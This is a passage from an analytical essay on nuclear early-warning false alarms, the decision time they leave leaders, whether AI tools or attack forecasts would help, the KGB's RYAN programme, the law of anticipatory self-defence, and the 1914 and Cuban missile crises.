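An unresolved alarm would lead to war only if leaders believed it and chose to launch. In peacetime, one sensor's unexplained signal would be very unlikely to lead to that. The risk is greater in a crisis. According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote in their appendix, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two of them were enough for a high-confidence warning. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, a false signal from a single kind of sensor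 could therefore produce a high-confidence warning.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate how often an alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur during a lengthy crisis. They assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning, and concluded that such an alarm would occur about 50% of the time.

The simple model can produce a result of that size. Take the 78 possible threats of 1979 as λ, and 3.5 minutes as τ, the middle of the range that Barrett and colleagues use. Assume a crisis of 30 days, as long as US forces were on heightened alert over Cuba in 1962, and that alarms arrive independently. The table uses three of the times from the timeline:

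| Time available for checking | Expected unresolved alarms in 30 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes (land-based missile, satellite report alone) | 0.007 | under 1% |
| 10 minutes (land-based missile, after radar confirmation) | 0.37 | 31% |
| 4 minutes (submarine missile, satellite report alone) | 2.0 | 87% |

The chance reaches 50% at just under eight minutes. Wallace and colleagues' estimate therefore follows naturally from their assumptions, but a few minutes more or less would have changed it greatly. The table also exaggerates the danger, because it treats each of the 78 detections as if it could have been mistaken for whichever attack is in question.

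In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) objected on similar grounds to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey. They counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that retaliation would be automatic if the officers took too long. The conferences had become more frequent partly because the sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the Joint Chiefs had changed the rules for calling a conference. Marsh found that accidental war was not very probable under a launch-under-attack policy, but significantly more likely under launch on warning. Barrett and colleagues add that Wallace and colleagues estimated only the danger once a crisis had begun, not the chance that one would begin.

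The alarms also show a weakness in the exponential assumption. With an average of 2 minutes, only about one alarm in nine million would last at least 32 minutes, as the formal process did on 3 June 1980. Even if the officers' real doubts ended within minutes, serious alarms seem to take longer than routine ones. The 1979 test scenario took about six minutes, and *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) records a seven-minute conference about a computer mistake in a radar system. A force with four minutes to act would have had to decide before any of these ended.

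Estimates of the later steps have an even weaker basis. Barrett and colleagues had only one peacetime case for judging how likely leaders are to launch once a false alarm reaches them. In that case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, leaders chose not to launch. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never used the briefcase that day, Barrett and colleagues had no peacetime case to draw on.

### Would AI buy time?

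The argument for AI in early warning is that software that assesses sensor data faster leaves a larger T in the model, and better software should also make fewer errors, which lowers λ. Nuclear states have not ruled out such uses. Amoroso and colleagues list identifying launches, detecting preparations for a launch and even selecting a response. They agree that leaders need as much time as possible, and that it should be "quality" time in which to judge what the attack really is, but they warn that verification could use up the time saved.

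Whether the reply holds depends on how long the verification takes and what form it has. All the cases below assume 10 alarms a year:

| Case | T (minutes) | τ (minutes) | Unresolved alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| AI saves 4 minutes | 10 | 2 | 0.07 |
| AI saves 4 minutes, but a fixed check of its output takes 3 | 7 | 2 | 0.30 |
| AI saves 4 minutes, but alarms take twice as long to resolve | 10 | 4 | 0.82 |
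| AI saves no time, but alarms take half as long to resolve | 6 | 1 | 0.02 |

A short, fixed check reduces the benefit without cancelling it. Amoroso and colleagues' objection has more force if the software makes each alarm harder to explain, for instance because nobody can tell which data led to the software's conclusion. In this example, the benefit disappears once the average time to resolve an alarm rises from 2 minutes to 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Fewer alarms would help, but halving λ only halves the result, whereas the two times are in the exponent.

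The last row suggests that software would be more useful for helping officers explain an alarm than for assessing it faster. A program could check at once whether the sensors agree, whether someone has announced a rocket launch and whether a known object is falling out of orbit. These checks would have helped in October 1979 and in 1995. In June 1980, a very simple program could have compared NORAD's outgoing message with the sensor data, and NORAD added automatic checks of its messages afterwards.

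Software can also save only so much time, because it cannot make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. For land-based missiles in the timeline, 14 of the 24 minutes after the satellite report pass before the radar can detect them. In November 1979 officers noticed the anomalies within a minute, and the whole evaluation took less than six, so faster analysis could have saved at most a few minutes. A government that trusted its AI enough to act on the satellite data alone could save far more time, but it would lose the radar's independent check and rely on software that had never been tested on data from a real mass attack.

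During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, officers knew something was wrong partly because their displays disagreed, and in 1983 Petrov could compare the computer's alarm with the satellite's picture. A system that combined all the readings into one assessment might be right more often, but if it hid the separate readings, people would lose the quickest way to catch its mistakes. Designers can avoid this by showing the sensor data beside the assessment, as the American command posts did in 1980.

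Officers would still need time to check for false alarms even if the software were very accurate, because real attacks are far rarer than the missiles that Patriot crews faced in 2003. In the 18 months to June 1980, American officers examined 147 detections that might have been threats, and none was an attack.

### State positions on human control

In the 1980s, Soviet planners discussed a system in which a reserve command post would send launch orders automatically if sensors registered nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. Podvig writes that the idea lacked support among Soviet leaders and that the system never operated this way. The version the Soviet Union built, called Perimeter, still required someone in the chain of command to assess the situation.

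Amoroso and colleagues observe that the major nuclear powers now seem to agree that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable pledge by then.

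The difference in wording matters for early warning because a promise that covers only the decision allows a machine to do all the work before it. A president with four minutes and one computer-generated assessment would still meet that promise, since a human would be making the decision. The word "informing" could cover the warning system too, but the three governments did not specify how much a person has to check or how long they should have to do it.

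In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, including warning and communication systems. More than 100 states voted in favour, but the United States and Russia did not.

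## Predicted attacks and the decision to strike first

A missile-warning satellite detects rocket motors that are already burning, whereas a forecast concerns an attack that hasn't started and that the other government may not have decided on. If the forecast is right, leaders can start deliberating days before a launch instead of a minute after it, which is more extra time than any improvement to radar could give them.

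Leaders who act on a predicted attack have to decide before there is any attack to observe. An officer who doubts a satellite's report of a launch can wait for radar to confirm it, but no sensor can confirm a launch planned for three days later. Acting on a forecast can also change what happens. If a government warns its enemy off and no attack comes, it may be impossible to tell whether the warning worked or the enemy never meant to attack. If the government strikes first, it may never learn whether the strike was necessary.

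### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Suppose the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 10,000, or about one attack every 190 years, and a forecasting system warns of an attack this week. The system raises the alarm in 99% of the weeks when an attack is coming (its sensitivity) and in 1% of the weeks when none is (its false-alarm rate).

Over a million such weeks there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. In the other 999,900 weeks it would raise 9,999 false alarms. The chance that this alarm is real is therefore:

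**99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%, or about 1%**

The system rarely makes a mistake, but there are about 10,000 peaceful weeks for every week with an attack, so most of its alarms are false. An alarm raises the probability of an attack about a hundredfold, from roughly 0.01 percent to 1 percent. That increase justifies taking new satellite pictures, but it is a very poor reason to start a war.

The answer changes with the base rate and the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is 99% in every row:

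| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Tense week | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |
| Crisis in which the other side takes precautions | 1 in 100 | 20% | 5% |

Leaders have good reason to take warnings more seriously in a crisis. But more of those warnings may be false, because a frightened opponent puts its forces on alert, which can look much like preparing to attack.

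The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for an alarm in an ordinary week to be as likely true as false. A system would have to run without a false alarm for about 575 years before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was that low. Developers could test it on many pairs of rival states at once, but they would have to assume that those pairs behave alike. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because no state has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival. The ICRC adds that adversaries can quickly make training data obsolete through deception.

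A second alarm from an independent source with the same error rates would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to about 50%. Sources that rely on the same information are not independent, so ten agents who have all read the same newspaper provide only one warning.

### RYAN's computer model and indicators

The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, tried to build a forecasting system of this kind, called RYAN from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents call it VRYAN, with a V for "surprise". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, describes the project in detail. The report remained secret until 2015.

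RYAN included a computer model that, according to the Board, went into service in 1979. About 200 KGB employees kept its 40,000 weighted data items up to date. The items reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB's experts considered the country safe from a first strike at 60 percent but would have preferred 70. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent. Below 40 percent, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the figure falling below 40 percent, but the Board found no sign that the model was tied to any war plan.

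The model measured relative strength, and the KGB added the assumption that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. A score of 45 was therefore not the probability of an attack, and no past case could show whether 40 was more dangerous than 50. The Board suspected that the number still appealed to Soviet leaders, since almost all of them had trained as engineers.

The other part was a worldwide search for signs of preparation. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was preparing for war. He gave a new institute until November to produce the first instructions for stations abroad, although its staff asked for more time.

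The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists what officers were looking for by then. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* puts the number of indicators at 292. Some were sensible, such as crews taking nuclear bombs out of storage or missile submarines leaving their base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Many had everyday explanations, such as a full car park at the White House, officials leaving dinners early or former presidents arriving in Washington. Both extensive military exercises and the cancellation of scheduled ones counted as signs. Emergency meetings of the National Security Council were also on the list, so a president who used a few days' warning to consult his advisers would have looked to the KGB as if he were planning an attack.

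With so many indicators, some would almost always appear by chance. If each independently had a 1% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any two-week period, about three would appear on average, and only about one period in 19 would have none.

Soviet specialists knew that the warning signs of an attack could mislead. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) reports a talk that a KGB general, Shapkin, gave to East German intelligence officers in August 1984. Shapkin warned them not to let the sheer number of signs deceive them. He also pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real surprise attack might not produce every sign on the list. He wanted to keep only the signs of steps an attacker would have to take.

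### How the reports became more alarming

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. The KGB had never required this before. The rule was good in principle, because regular reports of nothing would help headquarters judge how unusual a sign was, but Moscow undermined it by rewarding alarming news.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes the effect on the London station. Blood drives were on the list of indicators, so the station reported a local campaign for blood donors, and in March 1984 Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. That month the station sent a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. By custom, KGB cables did not name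 their specific sources, so headquarters could easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence. None of the London officers who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was close, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong. They kept sending what Moscow wanted, although they often missed the fortnightly deadline.

Rules like these raise the false-alarm rate without making the system better at catching real attacks. If an alarm sounded in half of all peaceful weeks, hearing one should raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000. The leaders in Moscow didn't discount the reports this way. The Board describes a cycle in which their anxiety produced more reports, which made them more anxious.

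### How dangerous was November 1983?

The best-known dispute about RYAN concerns Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after the Soviet satellite false alarm. NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons every year, but this time it tested new procedures and simulated a gradual move to full alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

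According to the Board, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe on 8 or 9 November to look for signs of an impending nuclear attack. Soviet air units suspended nearly all flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Some went to 30 minutes' readiness, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Just after the exercise, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment for an attack (National Security Archive, 2018).

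The Board had little doubt that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, but found it hard to say how worried they were. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which spent 12 years trying to get the report released, presents it as proof that the war scare was real.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Warsaw Pact records to reach the opposite conclusion. He found no document in which Soviet-bloc leaders considered a pre-emptive strike, or even the possibility that the exercise concealed an attack. Most accounts of a near-war go back to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence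 told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about it had not yet been made. Even Andropov had said privately in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

Miles has the better evidence about the computer. Wolf's note shows that the KGB set up a central RYAN division only in July 1984, and the names of its sections were still tentative that August. Such an unfinished system probably wouldn't have led anyone to launch a nuclear strike nine months earlier. But officers abroad were already searching for signs of attack, and the Soviet air force could react to an exercise without RYAN. The lack of documents about a planned strike is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and, as the Wilson Center notes, most of the East German papers on RYAN don't address Able Archer.

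Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against matching it. War on the Rocks, an online magazine, quotes him as saying there was "insufficient evidence" to raise the real alert level. The Board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly but on instinct, since nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid.

In 1984, American intelligence estimates dismissed the Soviet fears as propaganda. The Board wanted analysts instead to set out each plausible explanation and estimate both its probability and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. A frightened leader could misuse this method by applying it only to the possibility of an attack, reasoning that an attack is unlikely but that ignoring a real one would be catastrophic. To use the method properly, he would also have to consider the possibility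 that no attack is coming, because wrongly rejecting that explanation would mean starting a nuclear war without cause.

### The American case for earlier warning

A government can also use forecasts to avoid fighting. General Glen VanHerck described this as the aim of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series he began as head of US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), which defends North America. The first, a digital table-top exercise in December 2020, tested AI alerts about the movements of a major rival's forces, according to NORTHCOM. Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Developing, Testing AI Tools To Implement JADC2* (2021) reports that the second tested three "decision aids" in March 2021. The third, that July, involved all 11 US combatant commands and a scenario in which an enemy threatens a supply route such as the Panama Canal.

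Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reports VanHerck's claim that the software had in some instances cut a commander's decision cycle from days to minutes. In The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that the main improvement was in handling satellite images. Images that might previously have gone unexamined now received attention within minutes, which could give days of warning. VanHerck argued in The Watch (2021) that seeing days ahead "creates decision space". He told Air Force Magazine that he wanted options for deterrence and de-escalation, and "if we must, defeat options".

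A commander can have days of warning even when the decision cycle takes only minutes. If software detects an enemy fleet preparing to sail five days before the fleet could attack, and the staff have options ready in ten minutes, the commander has nearly five days to think, unless superiors also expect the decision in ten minutes.

The low base rate of attacks is also less of a problem for this use of forecasts, because even a 1% chance of attack can justify redirecting a satellite, postponing troops' leave or telephoning the other capital. Each is a small step and easy to reverse. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States publicised its intelligence warnings for weeks. The warnings did not prevent the invasion, but other governments had time to move embassy staff and prepare sanctions.

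The experiments provide limited evidence. Air University describes them as "technology risk-reduction experiments" with existing technology. They could show that commands were able to share data and receive alerts quickly. But an exercise built around a threat cannot show how often the software would raise an alarm in ordinary weeks, and the value of an alert depends heavily on that. VanHerck's examples also mostly concern detecting movements early. A fleet preparing to sail may be going to war or to an exercise, and faster image analysis doesn't reveal which.

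### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Even cautious responses can alarm the other side. If a forecast had led the United States to send tanker aircraft to stopover bases across the Atlantic, the flights would have matched an entry in the KGB's catalogue of warning signs.

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called it "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

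A simplified calculation shows when this fear becomes dangerous. Let p be the probability that the enemy will attack, and suppose that peace costs nothing. A government that cares only about its own losses would do better to strike first if:

**p > loss in a war it starts ÷ loss in a war the enemy starts**

If a state would lose 90 by striking first, 100 by being struck first, and nothing if neither side strikes, a first strike reduces its expected loss only when the probability of an enemy attack exceeds 90%. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons and reduce the loss to 20, the threshold falls to 20%. An alarm that implies a 1% chance of attack is far below both thresholds. But the probability of attack includes the chance that the enemy will strike out of fear. When one side puts its forces on alert, the other side's estimate of that probability rises, and if it responds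 with its own alert, the first side's estimate rises too. Both sides can correctly identify the other's preparations but misjudge the reason for them.

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles before the early 1980s, and new satellites and radars raised this to about 30. Then NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations cut the warning for Moscow to about eight minutes. The Soviets assumed the missile had a range of 2,500 km, but its actual range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

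Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was shortening its own preparations. Before 1980, submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours. By some point between 1982 and 1985, they had to be able to launch within 20 minutes. Soviet leaders also feared there would be no time to confer with their allies, so in 1981 the Warsaw Pact countries agreed that Moscow could order their forces to war without consulting them.

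All these steps made sense for a country that feared a surprise attack, but they left NATO with less warning of a Soviet one. Even years later, the Board could not tell whether Soviet forces in November 1983 had been preparing to strike first or making sure that they could retaliate. Forecasting software would have to rely on similarly ambiguous evidence. If both sides used such software and put forces on alert whenever it predicted an attack, the alerts could build up faster than diplomats could explain them. The ICRC similarly says that, at the strategic level, a conflict may be avoided or may escalate depending on how people respond to a machine's analysis.

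Schelling's main remedy was to make retaliatory forces hard to destroy, so that neither side gains much from striking first and the threshold in the formula stays high.

### Can a forecast show that an attack is imminent?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read these words literally and would allow force only once an attack has begun. Others accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, and they usually start from the Caroline case, a nineteenth-century dispute between Britain and the United States about the destruction of a steamboat.

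In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the Caroline, an American boat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Britain called this self-defence. In 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted this standard and maintained that it had met it.

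Read literally, Webster's formula allows force only when a government has no time to deliberate and no choice of means. The main advantage of a forecast is that it gives a government time and options, so the earlier the forecast, the harder it is to justify using force on the basis of it. With five days' warning, a government can complain to the Security Council, disperse its aircraft or threaten to retaliate.

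Many lawyers now find this too rigid and ask whether a state has reached its last chance to defend itself effectively, the end of the decision window. An attack expected in five days could then count as imminent if the enemy's submarines were about to leave port and disappear. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states should also consider the probability and likely scale of the attack and whether they would have another chance to act. He was writing about attacks by armed groups, but the same considerations apply to attacks by states.

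The looser test still requires evidence of a particular attack. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor to prevent a danger it expected years later, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. RYAN's score would not have justified a strike either, because it measured relative power, not whether the United States had decided to attack. A forecast that put the chance of attack at 90% would come closer, but only if someone could show that such forecasts come true nine times out of ten, and there are too few surprise attacks to test that.

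A forecast can direct analysts to better evidence, such as intercepted orders or pictures of crews loading warheads, which the government can then rely on instead. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and other governments can assess a photograph far more easily than the output of a secret model.

### Mistaken self-defence

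Amoroso and colleagues observe that legal scholars have written little about mistaken, or "putative", self-defence, and mostly in connection with cyberattacks. They find the problem more troubling in nuclear early warning because the consequences of a mistake would be worse.

On a strict view, good faith doesn't make a mistaken strike lawful. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective". On a lenient view, the law should judge leaders by what they could reasonably have believed at the time. The United States told the Security Council in 1988 that the Vincennes had acted in self-defence when it shot down Iran Air 655. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

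The argument for the lenient view is that leaders can act only on the information they have. But if a reasonable mistake made a first strike lawful, the country attacked would seem to have no right to fight back, even though it had done nothing wrong. One solution is to treat the mistake as an excuse, which reduces the attacker's blame but leaves the strike unlawful.

Even under the lenient view, a mistaken forecast would be a weak defence for striking first. A government that misreads a radar signal with four minutes left to respond can plausibly argue that it had no chance to check. If it had instead relied on a forecast for the following week, it would have had days to take new pictures, contact the other government and ask how many earlier alarms had been false.

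## Crises with days to decide: July 1914 and Cuba 1962

Attack forecasts are meant to give leaders days to think instead of minutes, but in two past crises leaders had days to think even though they had no forecast. In 1914, more than five weeks passed between an assassination in Sarajevo and a general European war. In 1962, US President John F. Kennedy had nearly a week between learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing his response.

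### How the time ran out in 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Britain, the last of the five great powers to join the war, entered it 37 days later:

| Period | Days | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June to 23 July | 25 | Austria-Hungary secures German support and secretly prepares an ultimatum to Serbia |
| 23 to 28 July | 5 | Serbia has 48 hours to answer, Britain proposes mediation, and Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
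| 28 July to 1 August | 4 | Russia mobilises, and Germany declares war on Russia |
| 1 to 4 August | 3 | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

For two-thirds of that time, most governments did not know that they were in a crisis. Holsti (1965) reports in *The 1914 Case* that a senior British diplomat doubted Austria would do anything serious. Austrian leaders took over three weeks to deliberate but left other governments a few days. They held back their ultimatum until the French president had left Russia, so that the two allies could not easily confer.

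Mobilisation then shortened the time further. To mobilise, an army called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier in thousands of trains on a fixed timetable. An army that finished first could attack one that was still assembling. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russian army was ready. Each day that Russia mobilised before Germany did left Germany less time to beat France. The plan also sent German troops into Belgium almost immediately, so for Germany mobilising practically meant going to war, while other countries could mobilise as a threat and then wait.

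The Russian government first considered mobilising only against Austria-Hungary, as a warning. Its generals objected that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation. Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, then gave way to his advisers and ordered it again the next day. His foreign minister then told the chief of staff to smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. One Russian general said of the mobilisation plan that "once the moment is chosen, everything is settled; there is no going back".

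On 1 August the Kaiser, who briefly hoped that Britain and France would stay out, asked to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The Kaiser had thought of an alternative in time, but the general staff had not prepared it, having stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern campaign the year before.

Much of the hurry came from a mistake about warfare. Van Evera (1984) notes that Europeans increasingly expected short wars in which the attacker would have the advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence stronger. Holsti adds that no country in 1914 could have crippled another's ability to fight back with one rapid blow. In the last week of the crisis, however, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could do this and intended to. This reciprocal fear of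 surprise attack made them think they had less time to decide than they did.

### Holsti's count of the leaders' messages

Holsti studied how stress had changed the way leaders saw time and their own options, using the published diplomatic documents of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Coders marked statements in the leaders' messages that treated time as a factor in a decision or described what a government could or could not do. The coders' agreement was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

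He divided the crisis into 12 periods with roughly equal amounts of text, so the early periods lasted much longer than the last ones. He then ranked the periods by how often leaders mentioned time relative to the volume of messages, and compared those up to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August. He used the Mann-Whitney U test, which counts how often a period in one group outranks a period in the other, to judge whether the difference could easily be due to chance.

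Leaders mentioned time pressure more often as the July 1914 crisis grew worse. They also tended to describe their own side as forced to act and their enemies as free to choose. When the Kaiser learned of Russia's preparations, he wrote "Then I must mobilize too!", and he told the Tsar that the Tsar could still avert disaster. He also thought Britain could calm the situation at once by speaking seriously to Russia and France. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, wrote that mediation could begin if only Germany would "press the button". If each government believes that only the others can stop, they may all use the remaining time to wait for each other.

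Diplomats may say they have no choice in order to shift the blame. Holsti checked for this and found that private documents, meant only for a government's own decision-makers, gave much the same results. It is harder to separate the effects of stress from those of real deadlines, which were closer on 31 July than on 10 July. Even calm leaders would have mentioned time more often as the deadlines approached. The lecture slides *Beyond the Realist Model* summarise Holsti's work as showing that stress makes time seem to pass faster and leads people to cut short their search for options. The messages from 1914 fit that description, but they show only what leaders wrote about their options, not how hard they looked for others.

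### Did leaders in 1914 want more time?

Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, argues that in each country that went to war, a group of about five to ten people chose war, or chose to risk it, and knew the dangers. He rejects the account of David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, who later wrote that the nations had "slithered over the brink" into war. The alliances did not force countries to fight, either. Italy was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary, but it declared itself neutral because Austria-Hungary had provoked the conflict.

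According to Herwig, German leaders decided on war after a full analysis, because they believed that their chances would worsen with time and that only war would preserve Germany's position as a great power. They expected Russia to grow stronger over the coming years. Austria's chief of staff reasoned similarly, saying that his country's chances had been good in 1912 and 1913 but that war was now a sheer gamble. Another week of talks would not have relieved this long-term time pressure.

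In early July, István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, opposed an attack on Serbia, and his Austro-Hungarian colleagues took about a week to win him over. They chose war even though they had time, contrary advice and a less violent option.

More time might have made a difference to people who were hesitating. Herwig acknowledges that both the Tsar and the Kaiser refused war at some point, and that their advisers persuaded them to change their minds. He also accepts that weak nerves, misjudged intentions and problems with timing played a part. The political scientist Jack Levy takes a position in between, concluding that war was already likely when the archduke died, and that leaders had a little room to manoeuvre but lost it as the crisis went on.

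Mediation would have needed trust as well as time. The historian Samuel Williamson describes in *Origins of WWI* (2015) how Britain agreed in the spring of 1914 to begin naval talks with Russia. German intelligence found out almost immediately, but when asked, Grey denied that any talks were under way. Germany therefore had reason to distrust him when he offered to mediate a few months later.

### Kennedy's advisers change course

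An American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy about them at 8:45 a.m. on 16 October, and the president's advisers met three hours later. Kennedy secretly recorded the discussion. He concluded near the end that "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles", according to the transcript in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*. He left open only whether to bomb other targets as well and whether to invade. The advisers discussed a naval blockade that morning, but mainly as an addition to an air strike.

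They met again at 6:30 that evening, as recorded in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, edited by Naftali and Zelikow. The CIA's deputy director estimated that all the missiles could be operational within two weeks, and one of them much sooner. Bundy asked how anyone knew what these missiles were, since acting on a bad guess would be "really catastrophic". The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had spent part of the day trying to prove that they were not medium-range, and had failed.

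McNamara then described a course between diplomacy and an air strike. The United States would announce that it was watching Cuba, and would stop ships from bringing in more offensive weapons. He admitted that this plan had "some major defects", and most of the conversation returned to bombing. Still, about seven hours after the first meeting began, the advisers had heard the option that Kennedy eventually chose. It took another four days to work out the plan and for enough of them to support it.

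In *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, the political scientist Alexander George writes that one of Kennedy's first decisions was not to let anyone hurry him. On the morning tape Kennedy sounds less patient, saying that they can't wait two weeks. Part of the delay came from the military's need to prepare. McNamara reported that evening that the earliest sensible date for a strike was Saturday 20 October, because the air force needed new photographs and then had to prepare its pilots. He told Kennedy that the president did not have to decide yet. If planners had been able to prepare the strike in an afternoon, Kennedy would have had one less reason to wait.

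### What the extra days supplied

The first benefit was information. By 20 October, U-2s had flown nine missions over Cuba in six days. The advisers learned that 16 missiles were operational and could be fired about 18 hours after an order. McNamara now said an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*. If that proportion applied to the 16 operational missiles, about five would survive.

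Kennedy's advisers also had time to disagree and change their minds. On 17 October John McCone, the director of the CIA, wrote a memo, printed in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, proposing a 24-hour ultimatum followed by a massive strike. Three days later he opposed starting with an air strike and wanted a blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum. On 19 October the advisers met without the president and split into groups to write rival plans and criticise each other's. Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists 18 participants, including soldiers, diplomats, lawyers and a former secretary of state.

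It is unclear when Kennedy chose the blockade over an air strike. On the morning of 19 October he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin", and History News Network concludes that he had already decided on the blockade. But right after the meeting he asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open, according to *Saturday, October 20, 1962*.

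On the afternoon of 20 October Kennedy had both plans in writing. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them. McNamara replied that a strike would kill several thousand Russians and that the United States could then lose control of events. Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered the air force to be ready to strike the missile sites within about three days. He expected to know soon after the blockade began whether work on the sites had stopped. The blockade gave him more time and still let him use force later, whereas an air strike could not be undone.

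Having days to decide may also have helped psychologically. George (1986) explains in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* that moderate stress can improve people's performance, while severe stress harms it. People who first react defensively may go on to deal with a problem sensibly, but they need time to recover. His example is President Harry Truman, who responded to China's entry into the Korean War by blaming his Republican opponents before settling down to deal with it.

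Waiting also made any later air strike more dangerous. On the first morning McNamara said that a strike must come before the missiles were operational, because a surviving missile could hit the east coast. By 20 October, after four days of discussion, 16 of them were operational. Kennedy said that he and his advisers might look back and wish they had acted earlier.

The extra days did not correct every mistake. McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, when there were about 40,000. The Americans also did not know that these forces had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which the Soviets could have used against an invasion.

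### How secrecy preserved the time

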